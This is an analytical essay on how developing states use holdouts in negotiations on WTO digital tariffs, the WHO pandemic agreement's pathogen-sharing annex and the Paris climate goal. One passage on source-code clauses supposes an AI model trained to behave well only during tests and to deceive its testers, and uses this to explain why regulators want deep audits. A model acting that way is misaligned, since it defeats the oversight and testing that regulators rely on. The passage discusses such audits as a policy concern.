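The most quoted estimate comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Its economist Rashmi Banga updated the figures in a South Centre paper, *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* (Banga, 2022). She starts from 49 kinds of product that companies once shipped and now often sell online, such as films, music, books, software and video games. World imports of these goods grew by about 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2010. She assumes that demand kept growing at that rate and that whatever no longer passed through customs had moved online.

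| Step | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports if growth had continued at 8 percent | $255 billion | $321 billion |
| Physical imports actually recorded | $116 billion | $117 billion |
| Difference, counted as online imports | $139 billion | $204 billion |
| Developing countries' lost revenue | $10 billion | $14 billion |

The last row uses *bound* tariffs, the highest rates each member has promised not to exceed. These averaged 12.6 percent for developing countries, while the rates these countries actually charged averaged 6.5 percent. On about $80 billion of online imports in 2017, the first rate would raise $10 billion and the second about $5 billion. The choice of rate matters even more for the least-developed countries, whose ceilings average 50.3 percent and whose actual rates average 11.5 percent. Banga's figures therefore show what governments could lawfully have collected if they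 had raised every duty to its limit and nobody had bought less.

The assumed growth rate of 8 percent is also generous. When a household replaces twenty discs a year with one streaming subscription, its online spending does not rise by the price of twenty discs. Banga defends the rate as cautious by comparing it with the revenue growth of digital sellers between 2011 and 2017, which ranged from 10 percent a year for video games and Microsoft to 37 percent for Netflix and 50 percent for music streaming. But the highest of these figures cover only online sales, which grew partly by replacing discs, so they do not show how fast total spending grew.

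Members cannot agree on what the moratorium covers, so economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed to take the highest estimate of lost revenue, then about $8 billion, and compare it with government revenue, according to *The Case for the E-Commerce Moratorium*. The OECD's *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e‑commerce Moratorium*, by Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez (2023), puts the possible loss at 0.68 percent of customs revenue on average, or 0.1 percent of all government revenue. It also says most countries could make up the money with a well-designed value added tax, which domestic sellers pay as well.

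The two sides are partly answering different questions, since $10 billion spread over a hundred treasuries can be a small share of each one's revenue. They also disagree about the total. IISD's *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* gives an OECD figure of $280 million a year, and attributes the gap to different assumptions and differences in what each side counts.

Some countries lose more than the average. Banga cites work by the economist Simon Evenett in which the lost duties exceed 3 percent of other tax revenue in Congo, Fiji, Malawi and Rwanda. Evenett thinks modest growth in domestic taxes could replace them. Banga replies that citizens would then pay more to protect the profits of foreign technology companies, though they would probably also pay part of a customs duty through higher prices. Her stronger argument is about the scope of the ban on duties, because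 imports of services delivered across borders came to $705 billion in 2017, almost nine times the value of the digitised goods. If the ban covers these services, governments give up a tax base that nobody has properly measured, at a time when AI is moving more services online.

### Yaoundé, March 2026

Much of the old opposition had softened by the time ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. India had become one of the five largest exporters of digitally delivered services, with sales of $328 billion in 2025. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, reports that India now supported extending the moratorium to 2030 if members also addressed a question about patent disputes. The ACP Group proposed renewing the moratorium until the next conference. The United States had wanted a permanent ban but reduced its demand to nearly five years. Brazil and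 Türkiye insisted on two years.

Diplomats told AFP that Brazil blocked the text at the last minute to protest the lack of progress on agriculture. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026) quotes Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, on the farm talks: "We cannot allow this to continue." Brazil also argued that AI and 3D printing were changing trade too fast for a long commitment, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The American government blamed the "two members" that preferred to let the ban lapse. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) blames Washington for refusing to accept a short renewal.

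Technology seems to have been the lesser reason, judging by a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. One compromise would have extended the ban for four years with a further year's notice, and Brazil countered with four years and a review halfway through. A government mainly afraid of unforeseen technology is unlikely to have let such a small difference decide the matter. Agriculture is the better explanation, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Brazil obtained nothing on farming, and Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Reuters that its attempt to trade one subject for the other had not worked.

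The conference closed in the early hours of 30 March, more than twelve hours late. *MC14 Reactions* (2026), which reprints the chair's summary, lists three adopted decisions: on small economies, help for developing countries with product standards, and fishing subsidies. Ministers sent the e-commerce text and a draft plan for WTO reform back to Geneva, and the moratorium expired.

Many ministers had gone home by then. According to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), Cameroon's government complained in September that the "vast majority" of ministers had left each of the last four conferences before the decisions began. A small delegation without its minister has little authority to accept a new compromise at midnight, so the few who stay do the bargaining.

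Talks resumed in Geneva in May. Türkiye withdrew its objection, but Brazil still refused a four-year extension. The United States and 18 other members, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Argentina, then promised not to charge duties on one another's transmissions (The Nation, *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*). Jose counts 23 members by the end of May. As of July, there was no sign that any country was about to start charging duties. The WTO's General Council, which acts for ministers between conferences, met again on 5 and 6 October but did not revive the moratorium (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

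### The e-commerce agreement and the rulebook

A separate group of members has spent years writing fuller rules for digital trade, covering subjects such as electronic contracts, consumer protection and spam. Singapore, Australia and Japan led the talks, which grew out of the 2017 ministerial conference. Sixty-seven members now support the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which includes its own permanent ban on digital tariffs. They want to add it to Annex 4, the section of the WTO's rulebook for plurilateral agreements, but any one member can block this by objecting.

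The rule is so strict because members of a plurilateral agreement can use the WTO's staff, budget and dispute settlement system, which belong to all WTO members. In a September 2026 submission, reported in The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026), India objects that side agreements could absorb money meant for technical assistance and draw negotiators away from subjects that matter more to poor countries. India has a particular interest in this because, if rich countries can get new rules on digital trade or investment without it, they have less reason to give it a permanent solution on food stocks.

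Supporters answer that the agreement places no obligations on members that do not join. Pakistan, one of the critics, has said that it has no problem with the content. India and South Africa were among those that refused when the group first asked to bring the agreement into the WTO. India was the only member to object in Yaoundé to a similar agreement to make investment easier, which more than 120 members support.

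In March the 67 therefore announced that they would apply their agreement through "interim arrangements" while they kept asking for entry. They also asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives and keeps the ratifications. This brought new opponents. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July in which several governments asked on what authority she had accepted the role. The American delegation said the deal was not a WTO agreement. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to serve as depositary and that WTO rules did not forbid it. China and Singapore defended the arrangements.

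The two frontier states took opposite sides, China with the European Union and Japan, and the United States with India. The dispute continued in October, when the United States again criticised the director-general and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Although India's veto has kept the agreement out of the WTO rulebook, 67 governments are carrying it out.

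### Source code, data and AI audits

Some trade agreements also forbid governments from demanding a software product's *source code*, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for selling or using the product in their territory. Companies want this protection because a competitor or a hostile government could copy the code. A related clause forbids governments from restricting the movement of data across borders.

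Trade clauses that limit governments' power to demand source code or require local data storage could hinder AI audits. An inspector who suspects that a developer trained a model to behave well only during tests may need the training code and records as well as the finished system. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators obtain source code in some circumstances, for example when they cannot otherwise establish whether a high-risk system complies. A law requiring every developer to hand over its code before launch would conflict more directly with the source code clauses. The data clauses raise the same problem if a government wants incident records kept on local servers, where its inspectors can reach them.

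| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (Pacific countries, 2018) | Source code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure; orders to modify code so that it complies with the law |
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada, 2020) | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | A regulator or court may require it for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding |
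| EU–UK agreement (2021) | Source code | Courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect the safety of users online |
| WTO e-commerce agreement | No such clause | Not applicable |

Defenders of the clauses point to these exceptions and to the general ones that most trade agreements copy from WTO law, which cover national security and measures necessary to protect life or health. The CPTPP also lets governments restrict data flows for a legitimate public purpose, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or go further than the purpose requires. Defenders argue that a regulator with a real safety concern can always get what it needs, and that the clauses stop only those who want to steal technology.

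That argument is more convincing for an inquiry after an accident than for prevention. The North American exception covers a "specific" investigation or inspection, and a company could argue that routine checks on every new model do not qualify. To use the health exception, a government has to show that its measure is necessary. For a tail risk, it would have to do so without any past catastrophe as evidence. The security exception may not help either, since a WTO panel in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia limited part of it to emergencies such as war.

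The clauses may also restrict less than critics fear. An AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and it is unsettled whether weights count as source code. Testers can also discover many dangerous abilities by questioning a model, without seeing its code. The clauses mainly threaten the deepest audits, which a government would want if it feared that a model was deceiving its testers.

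The WTO e-commerce agreement has no source-code clause because of the United States, a frontier state. The United States had pressed for clauses on source code and data flows, but it withdrew its support in October 2023 to leave room for domestic rules on large technology companies. The negotiating group then left the clauses out of the text it published in July 2024. The developing countries that oppose the agreement had little to do with this. They also would not have needed a veto to protect their own regulators, because they could have stayed out of the agreement. A veto preserves room for safety rules when a trade rule would bind every member, or when a government expects pressure to join later.

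That pressure is real, and Chile, Malaysia, Peru and Vietnam have already accepted the source-code clause in the CPTPP. A government that keeps the right to demand source code may still be unable to exercise that right if its market is small, because the developer can stop selling there.

### What the refusals cost

In 2014 other members had no good substitute for India's consent, but by 2026 the United States did. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that dozens of countries had already promised not to tax American digital products, and that Washington would work outside the WTO if it had to. Greer (2026), in *Another Fish Story From the WTO*, wrote that the organisation "isn't a serious forum". Kanth (2026), in *USTR warns of “new trading order” as US rejects interim e-com deal*, reports that Greer had earlier said in a statement for Yaoundé that the benefits of bilateral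 and plurilateral deals would go to their partners, not to "free riders".

Governments reported 380 regional trade agreements in force in January 2026, up from 283 ten years earlier. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, notes that such agreements tend to multiply when WTO talks break down. Countries also sign them for reasons unrelated to the WTO, so vetoes there can explain only part of the increase. A poor country negotiates these agreements without a coalition, and often without enough lawyers to keep track of its commitments to each partner.

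A government can keep a right at the WTO but lose it in a bilateral deal, as Indonesia did. Indonesia was the only member to prepare a tariff category for downloads, and it argued for years that it was entitled to do so. It has now agreed to abolish the category in a framework deal with the United States. Jose cites a study of nine recent American tariff deals, which found that the United States obtained promises on data flows, digital taxes and customs duties by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, and offered no new access to its own market in return.

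Some of the coalitions that refuse plurilateral agreements are also divided over them. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the ACP Group says nothing in favour of such agreements, yet two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment. India softened its position in September. After a summit with Brazil, China and other large emerging economies endorsed "pathways" for plurilateral agreements, India proposed common safeguards under which the WTO might admit them. India can still refuse any particular agreement, so it has some chance of getting safeguards that protect countries that don't join.

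The replacement deals may also lack some of the exceptions for health, safety or public morals that full trade agreements usually contain. Jose warns that governments may be giving these up when they join the May pact on digital tariffs or sign American framework deals that omit them. A country that accepted a source-code clause without these exceptions would have none to cite when its regulator wanted to inspect an AI system.

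## The pandemic agreement and the sharing of virus samples

Developing states have a bargaining advantage in pandemic negotiations that they lacked at the WTO. New viruses often appear first in their countries, and scientists elsewhere need samples to track them, develop tests and design vaccines. Developing states have twice refused to promise those samples without something in return. Indonesia did so alone in 2007, and a much larger coalition has done so in the global pandemic treaty talks that began in 2021.

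### Indonesia's refusal

For half a century, laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) had collected new influenza viruses every year, mainly from Asia. A WHO committee picked the strains most likely to spread, and companies made vaccines against them. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) put production at 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of which went to people in rich countries. Companies got the viruses for free, and the countries that sent them had no claim on the vaccines.

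At the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus, after an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given the WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia's samples mattered because it had so many of the cases. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2007) counted 81 infected people there by mid-February 2007, 63 of whom had died, more than in any other country. Scientists feared that H5N1 would mutate and spread easily between people, and they needed fresh samples to see whether that was happening.

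The Indonesian government claimed the viruses as its sovereign property, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states control over the genetic resources in their territory. Fidler, a legal scholar, considers the analogy weak, because that treaty protects resources that a country has conserved or cultivated, while Indonesia was trying to eradicate H5N1. The American delegation replied that the revised International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks, obliged states to share samples without preconditions. But those rules took effect only in June 2007, and they require states to provide "public health information" without expressly mentioning samples. Fidler concludes that possession mattered more than either legal argument, because anyone who needed the viruses had to bargain with the government that held them.

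Indonesia's government expected to get little vaccine whether it cooperated or not, so it had less to lose by refusing than a country that expected early doses. This made the refusal easier to sustain, even though Indonesians were among the people most at risk if scientists missed a dangerous mutation.

In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to Indonesia and five other developing countries, partly to help them manufacture vaccines, but Indonesia continued to withhold virus samples. In May the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, asked the organisation's director-general to create a vaccine stockpile, draft standard terms for sharing viruses and propose ways to distribute pandemic vaccines fairly. Indonesia agreed to resume sharing, but by August it had sent only three specimens, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing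 H5N1 samples* (2007), and a laboratory in Japan found no live virus in the samples it received. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* reported that Indonesia was supplying the network again by February 2008.

### The influenza framework of 2011

Governments then spent three more years arguing about the contract to accompany each sample. Developing states wanted it to include benefits for the supplying country and to settle whether recipients could patent what they made. Developed states wanted to leave both out, and the 2009 Assembly ended without agreement on either, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*.

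In 2011 the Assembly endorsed a compromise, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national laws on access to pathogens, explains that the framework uses two standard contracts. Laboratories in the WHO's influenza network exchange viruses under the first. A company outside the network that wants a virus must sign the second, which is legally binding, with the WHO. This second contract, WHO's *SMTA 2*, requires makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it leaves the factory. Industry also pays an annual contribution, which the WHO spends on preparing countries with weak health systems, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*.

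WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, $350 million in contributions and a claim on about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. Countries had shared viruses for decades without obtaining anything comparable. But the world has not had an influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the promised vaccine. A government without enough vaccine for its own population might forbid them to export it.

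The framework also has two large gaps. It covers only influenza, and its definition of the materials that require a contract leaves out genetic sequence data. A company that can work from a published sequence may therefore never need to sign one. The first gap mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the framework did not apply. By the end of 2021, three-quarters of people in wealthy countries had received two doses of vaccine, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2 percent had received one.

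### From an option to a duty

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. African governments and their allies wanted to extend the influenza bargain to every pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The Peninsula reported that they objected to handing over pathogens and data if other countries could again cut them off from the resulting products. States with large drug industries resisted compulsory terms, and drug companies offered a voluntary alternative. In the Berlin Declaration, which the industry federation IFPMA endorsed, the companies pledge to reserve part of their production for priority groups in lower-income countries.

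The developing states started from different positions. Brazil and Namibia both pushed hard for benefit-sharing and already had national laws on it, but Brazil also has a substantial pharmaceutical industry. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*, a study of low- and middle-income countries, finds that this industry gives Brazil more bargaining power over benefits.

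*Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023), by KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, reports that the draft of February 2023 already included a figure of 20 percent, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. At that stage it was only one of several options manufacturers could choose from. The coalition changed the promise's legal status in the spring of 2025, when negotiators made the same 20 percent a commitment for every participating manufacturer. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), from the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls this "one of the key requests of developing countries".

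Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO (2025)) requires each participating manufacturer, in a pandemic emergency, to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices, "with flexibility based on the nature and capacity" of the company. A factory that makes 10 million doses a month would aim to provide 2 million, of which at least 1 million would be free. The flexibility applies to the second million, so a small company might reserve fewer doses.

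| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic | All pathogens with pandemic potential, with the definition still open |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the materials that require a contract | Inside the system, on terms still open |
| Who must contribute | Companies that receive viruses from the WHO network | "Participating manufacturers", still undefined |
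| Share of production | At least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10 percent of vaccine | Target of 20 percent, with at least 10 percent donated |
| Status in November 2026 | In operation | Not open for signature |

The WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need, "with particular attention" to developing countries. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so 20 percent of production would not give them equal access. It could, however, protect health workers and the most vulnerable early on. The percentages apply only after the WHO declares a pandemic emergency. For lesser international emergencies, the annex need only include "options" for access.

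Developing states obtained less on manufacturing. After more than 24 hours of continuous talks, the last dispute was over whether companies' transfers of technology should be strictly voluntary. The final text provides for transfers "as mutually agreed" and defines that phrase as "willingly undertaken".

They also weakened the rules on prevention. Developed states wanted an annex with detailed duties to prevent and monitor outbreaks, but most developing states opposed it vehemently, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that generally supports their positions. The two sides compromised on non-binding guidance. The group points out that the agreement does not assure poorer countries of any additional money for prevention. Those countries would have had to pay for surveillance that protects everyone, while richer states with more laboratories already met much of the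 standard. A coalition of developing states had therefore removed binding duties aimed directly at a catastrophic risk, which the G77 did not do in the UN talks on AI.

### The vote and the American withdrawal

Under the WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so a single state cannot block one. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, a sceptic of COVID-19 vaccines, wanted his delegation to challenge the pandemic agreement, and it insisted on a vote in committee on 19 May 2025, according to Reuters' *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025). The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, and IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists 11 abstentions: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The full Assembly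 adopted the text by consensus the next day.

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sent the Assembly a video in which he called the organisation "moribund" and urged other ministers to treat the American departure as "a wake-up call", according to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025).

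The US withdrawal leaves one of the world's largest drug industries outside the treaty. American companies could still sign contracts under it, because those contracts are with the WHO and don't require a company's government to have ratified the agreement. They would have a reason to sign if they could not get the pathogens otherwise. But the United States has begun asking African governments for specimens and outbreak data in bilateral health aid agreements, which could give it a supply outside the WHO system.

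### The unfinished annex

Governments reached agreement in 2025 partly by postponing the hardest question, how countries would share pathogens and companies would share products. An annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing must still set the terms. Under Article 31, no state can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

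Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and asked for another year, with a special session of the Assembly possible in 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Their ninth round ended on 13 November, again without a text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, mentions progress on legally binding benefit-sharing and three more rounds between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The agreement is therefore still not open for signature a year and a half after its adoption.

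The main dispute is over who must sign a contract, and when. In September 2026, several groups of developing states called for standard, legally binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African states want regional centres to keep control of pathogen data, and they want manufacturers to sign before they get access to it. The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity alliance, answered him, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to."

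Article 12 already requires contracts with participating manufacturers, but a company that can get the data without participating has little reason to promise 20 percent of its production. Developed countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The WHO would then not know which companies had used a sequence and could not ask them for vaccines in return.

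Researchers have good reason to want open data. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers started work within days. A contract that takes weeks to negotiate would delay such work when speed matters most. Users could accept standard terms online in minutes, but only if the databases verified users' identities. The agreement requires negotiators to address both open access and traceability but does not specify how to reconcile them.

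Negotiators have also not settled which pathogens the system covers, whether influenza stays under its own framework, or what role laboratories and sequence databases should have. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagrees, and said in July that "the next pandemic will not wait."

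### Why the samples gave leverage

States with large drug industries cannot secure most of the protection against a pandemic through an agreement among themselves, because an outbreak can begin in a country outside their group. A WHO official quoted by the National Academies made this point about influenza, in which an important strain could emerge anywhere at any time. Influenza viruses also keep changing, so rich states cannot collect samples once and then stop cooperating. Developing states have no obvious equivalent to this leverage in AI negotiations, though control over sites for data centres might become one.

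A single country can lose its leverage quickly. Brazilian law restricted foreign researchers' access to Zika samples during the 2016 outbreak, and the two sides were still discussing terms when the virus reached Puerto Rico, an American territory. American government scientists could then collect their own samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. A country's samples are most valuable while it is the only one with an outbreak, but withholding them is also most dangerous then. A coalition is harder to bypass because a new virus may well appear first in one of its members.

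Sequence data weakens this leverage further. Once a genome is online, companies anywhere can begin designing a vaccine without the physical virus, and the country that published it can't take it back. Developing states are therefore trying to put conditions on the data as well as the samples. If they fail, the samples, their main bargaining asset, will lose value as companies depend less on them.

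### What holding out gained and cost

The results since 2007 favour the tactic. Poor countries that relied on goodwill were near the end of the queue for influenza vaccines, and again for COVID-19 vaccines. Indonesia's refusal led to a system with signed contracts and regular payments, and the later coalition made an optional 20 percent share mandatory, at least on paper. Fidler, who rejected much of Indonesia's legal case, accepted that withholding samples had forced richer states to deal with a problem they had neglected.

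Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples also risked other people's lives. Garrett and Fidler called it "potentially dangerous for global public health" and noted that the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people. H5N1 did not start a pandemic in 2007, but Indonesia could not have known in advance that it wouldn't. If the virus had begun to spread between people there, scientists might have detected it late, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die.

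Besides vaccine sharing, the delay to the Pandemic Agreement holds up provisions on surveillance, research and supply chains. Those provisions can't bind anyone until states can sign and ratify the agreement, although the Assembly has urged governments to apply them voluntarily in an emergency. The coalition is only partly responsible for the delay, because the EU and its allies could end the dispute by accepting contracts much like those that companies already sign for influenza.

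Developing states might accept the delay because a stronger annex could soon make up for it. Suppose a weak annex would secure 5 percent of production for the WHO and a strong one 20 percent, and that a pandemic is equally likely in every year. If the coalition waits a year for the strong annex, it loses the 5 percent for that year but gains 15 percentage points in each later year, so it makes up the loss within four months of getting the strong annex. The yearly probability of a pandemic doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally. Even if waiting had only a one in ten chance of producing the strong annex, the expected gain would equal the loss after about 40 months.

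Developing states could instead accept a weak annex and try to improve it later, but by then they would already have promised to share their pathogens. Amendments need a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, and they bind only the parties that accept them.

This arithmetic leaves out the benefits that a weak annex would bring to everyone, such as faster warning of an outbreak. The larger these benefits are, the longer better terms would take to make up for a year without them. The arithmetic also assumes that the risk is the same every year. If most of the risk fell in the next year or two, the coalition could lose most of the protection while it waited for better terms.

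## Small island states and India in the climate negotiations

Small island states hold nothing that richer states need, so they could not copy Indonesia's tactic of withholding virus samples. They emit less than 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so other states gain little from their promises to cut emissions. Yet they brought a limit of 1.5°C of global warming into the Paris Agreement of 2015, although China, India and Saudi Arabia had resisted it. India used the same negotiations to defend its right to burn coal. India and most of the islands belong to the G77, so much of this dispute took place inside one bloc.

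The parties to the UN climate convention of 1992 decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The president of each annual conference has some freedom to decide whether consensus exists. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president adopted an agreement over Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity. In Baku in 2024, India complained that the president had declared a finance deal adopted before the Indian delegate could speak.

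### From Copenhagen to the expert review

The islands negotiate through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), founded in 1990. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* listed 44 members and observers. In 2008, when governments generally treated 2°C of warming as the threshold of danger, AOSIS asked scientists at the Potsdam Institute, a German research centre, what that much warming would do to its members. A former negotiator for Tuvalu, quoted in Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, concluded from their work that it would be "disastrous".

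At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, Tuvalu and other island states, along with African states, called for a 1.5°C limit on warming. China and India did not support it, and critics blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing countries. By one account, Chinese delegates tried to remove the figure in the final hours, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked how they could expect his country "to go extinct". The Copenhagen Accord kept 2°C as the goal but said governments would consider 1.5°C.

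In Cancún a year later, the islands obtained something more useful, a review of whether 2°C was strict enough. It would end in 2015, when governments were due to agree a new treaty. Between June 2013 and February 2015, more than 70 experts answered about 260 questions from delegates, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). Thirty of the experts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The review found that 2°C was "inadequate" as a safe limit and that even 1.5°C would be more than some people could adapt to.

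Opponents then tried to stop governments from acting on the review. At a meeting in Bonn in June 2015, China, India and Saudi Arabia asked to shelve talks on a tighter goal, according to Darby's *China, India reject calls for tougher climate goal at UN talks*. In Paris that December, Saudi Arabia and India blocked a reference to the findings in the draft agreement. King's *Saudi Arabia, India quash UN study warning of 2C dangers* cites sources who said both governments saw the findings as a direct threat to economies that relied on oil and coal. An adviser to St Lucia who watched the session said the objectors gave no reasons.

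They objected too late to get the 1.5°C figure dropped. By then 106 countries, more than half of those present, supported it, and France and Germany had joined them.

### The High Ambition Coalition

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, met informally with ministers from rich and poor countries during 2015. In the second week of the Paris conference they appeared in public as the High Ambition Coalition, which included the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States joined the next day and Brazil shortly before the conference ended, but China and India did not join.

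The alliance gave the islands supporters who could offer money and cut their own emissions. The Europeans and Americans could no longer be accused of imposing a rich countries' agenda, since the countries in most danger were asking for even more. Monica Araya, an adviser to a forum of vulnerable countries, said that other developing countries were blocking those countries' ideas, and called this "the puzzle in the south" (AAP news agency, carried by the Australian broadcaster SBS).

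AOSIS wanted to keep warming "well below 1.5 degrees". In the final text, governments promised to hold it "well below 2°C" and to keep "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, describe the lower figure as aspirational. The islands also obtained a separate article on loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. In return, they had to accept a clause stating that the article creates no basis for liability or compensation, which the United States had insisted on.

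Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, told The Washington Post that the result was due to a "combination of science and morality". But the islands had made the moral case just as strongly in Copenhagen, where it failed. By Paris they also had the review and powerful allies. The treaty's design probably helped too, because each government sets its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement, so a state could accept 1.5°C as a shared goal without promising any particular cut.

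### The goal after Paris

The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, the islands' figure. In October 2018 the IPCC concluded that holding warming to that limit would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments must approve the summary of such reports line by line, which allowed Saudi Arabia to hold up a passage on sharp cuts in fossil fuels. It gave way only when the other participants were about to record its objection in a footnote. Two months later, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait stopped the annual climate conference in Katowice from formally welcoming the report. The findings were already public by then, and many governments and companies went on to adopt 2050 as the date for their net-zero targets.

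The next advance came from outside the climate talks. In 2019, 27 law students in the South Pacific began a campaign to take climate change to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court. Vanuatu adopted their idea and brought it to the UN General Assembly, where oil exporters had no veto. The Assembly requested an advisory opinion in March 2023 without a vote.

The court's fifteen judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They called 1.5°C the "primary temperature goal" and held that states must make "adequate contributions" towards it, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. They relied partly on later conference decisions, including governments' resolution in Glasgow to pursue 1.5°C. The 1.5°C goal, which had looked aspirational in 2015, had therefore gained legal weight without any amendment to the treaty.

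The International Court of Justice rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties alone define their legal obligations on climate change, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) emphasises. A government that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done, still has duties under general international law. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* calls the 1.5°C target legally binding. But the opinion is not binding, and the duty it describes is to make a serious effort, so missing the target does not automatically put a state in breach.

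### India and differentiated duties

India's main achievement rests on a principle in the 1992 convention, *common but differentiated responsibilities*. Under this principle, all states must act against climate change, but those that are richer and have emitted more must do more. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had binding targets. By 2015, India was the third-largest emitter, and rich countries wanted rules for everyone. India replied that an average Indian emitted less than 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and an average American about 16.

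Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris conference that developing countries needed room to grow within the world's remaining carbon budget. India wanted every part of the agreement to distinguish between developed and developing countries. Under Article 4, developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets over time. Abungu and colleagues have "no doubt" that pressure from India and its supporters made a big difference.

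India gets too much credit for the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the Paris Agreement. The principle was already 23 years old, and the phrase that qualifies it in the Paris text, "in the light of different national circumstances", came from a 2014 joint statement by the United States and China. India also made a concession, because every country must now submit a target and report on its progress.

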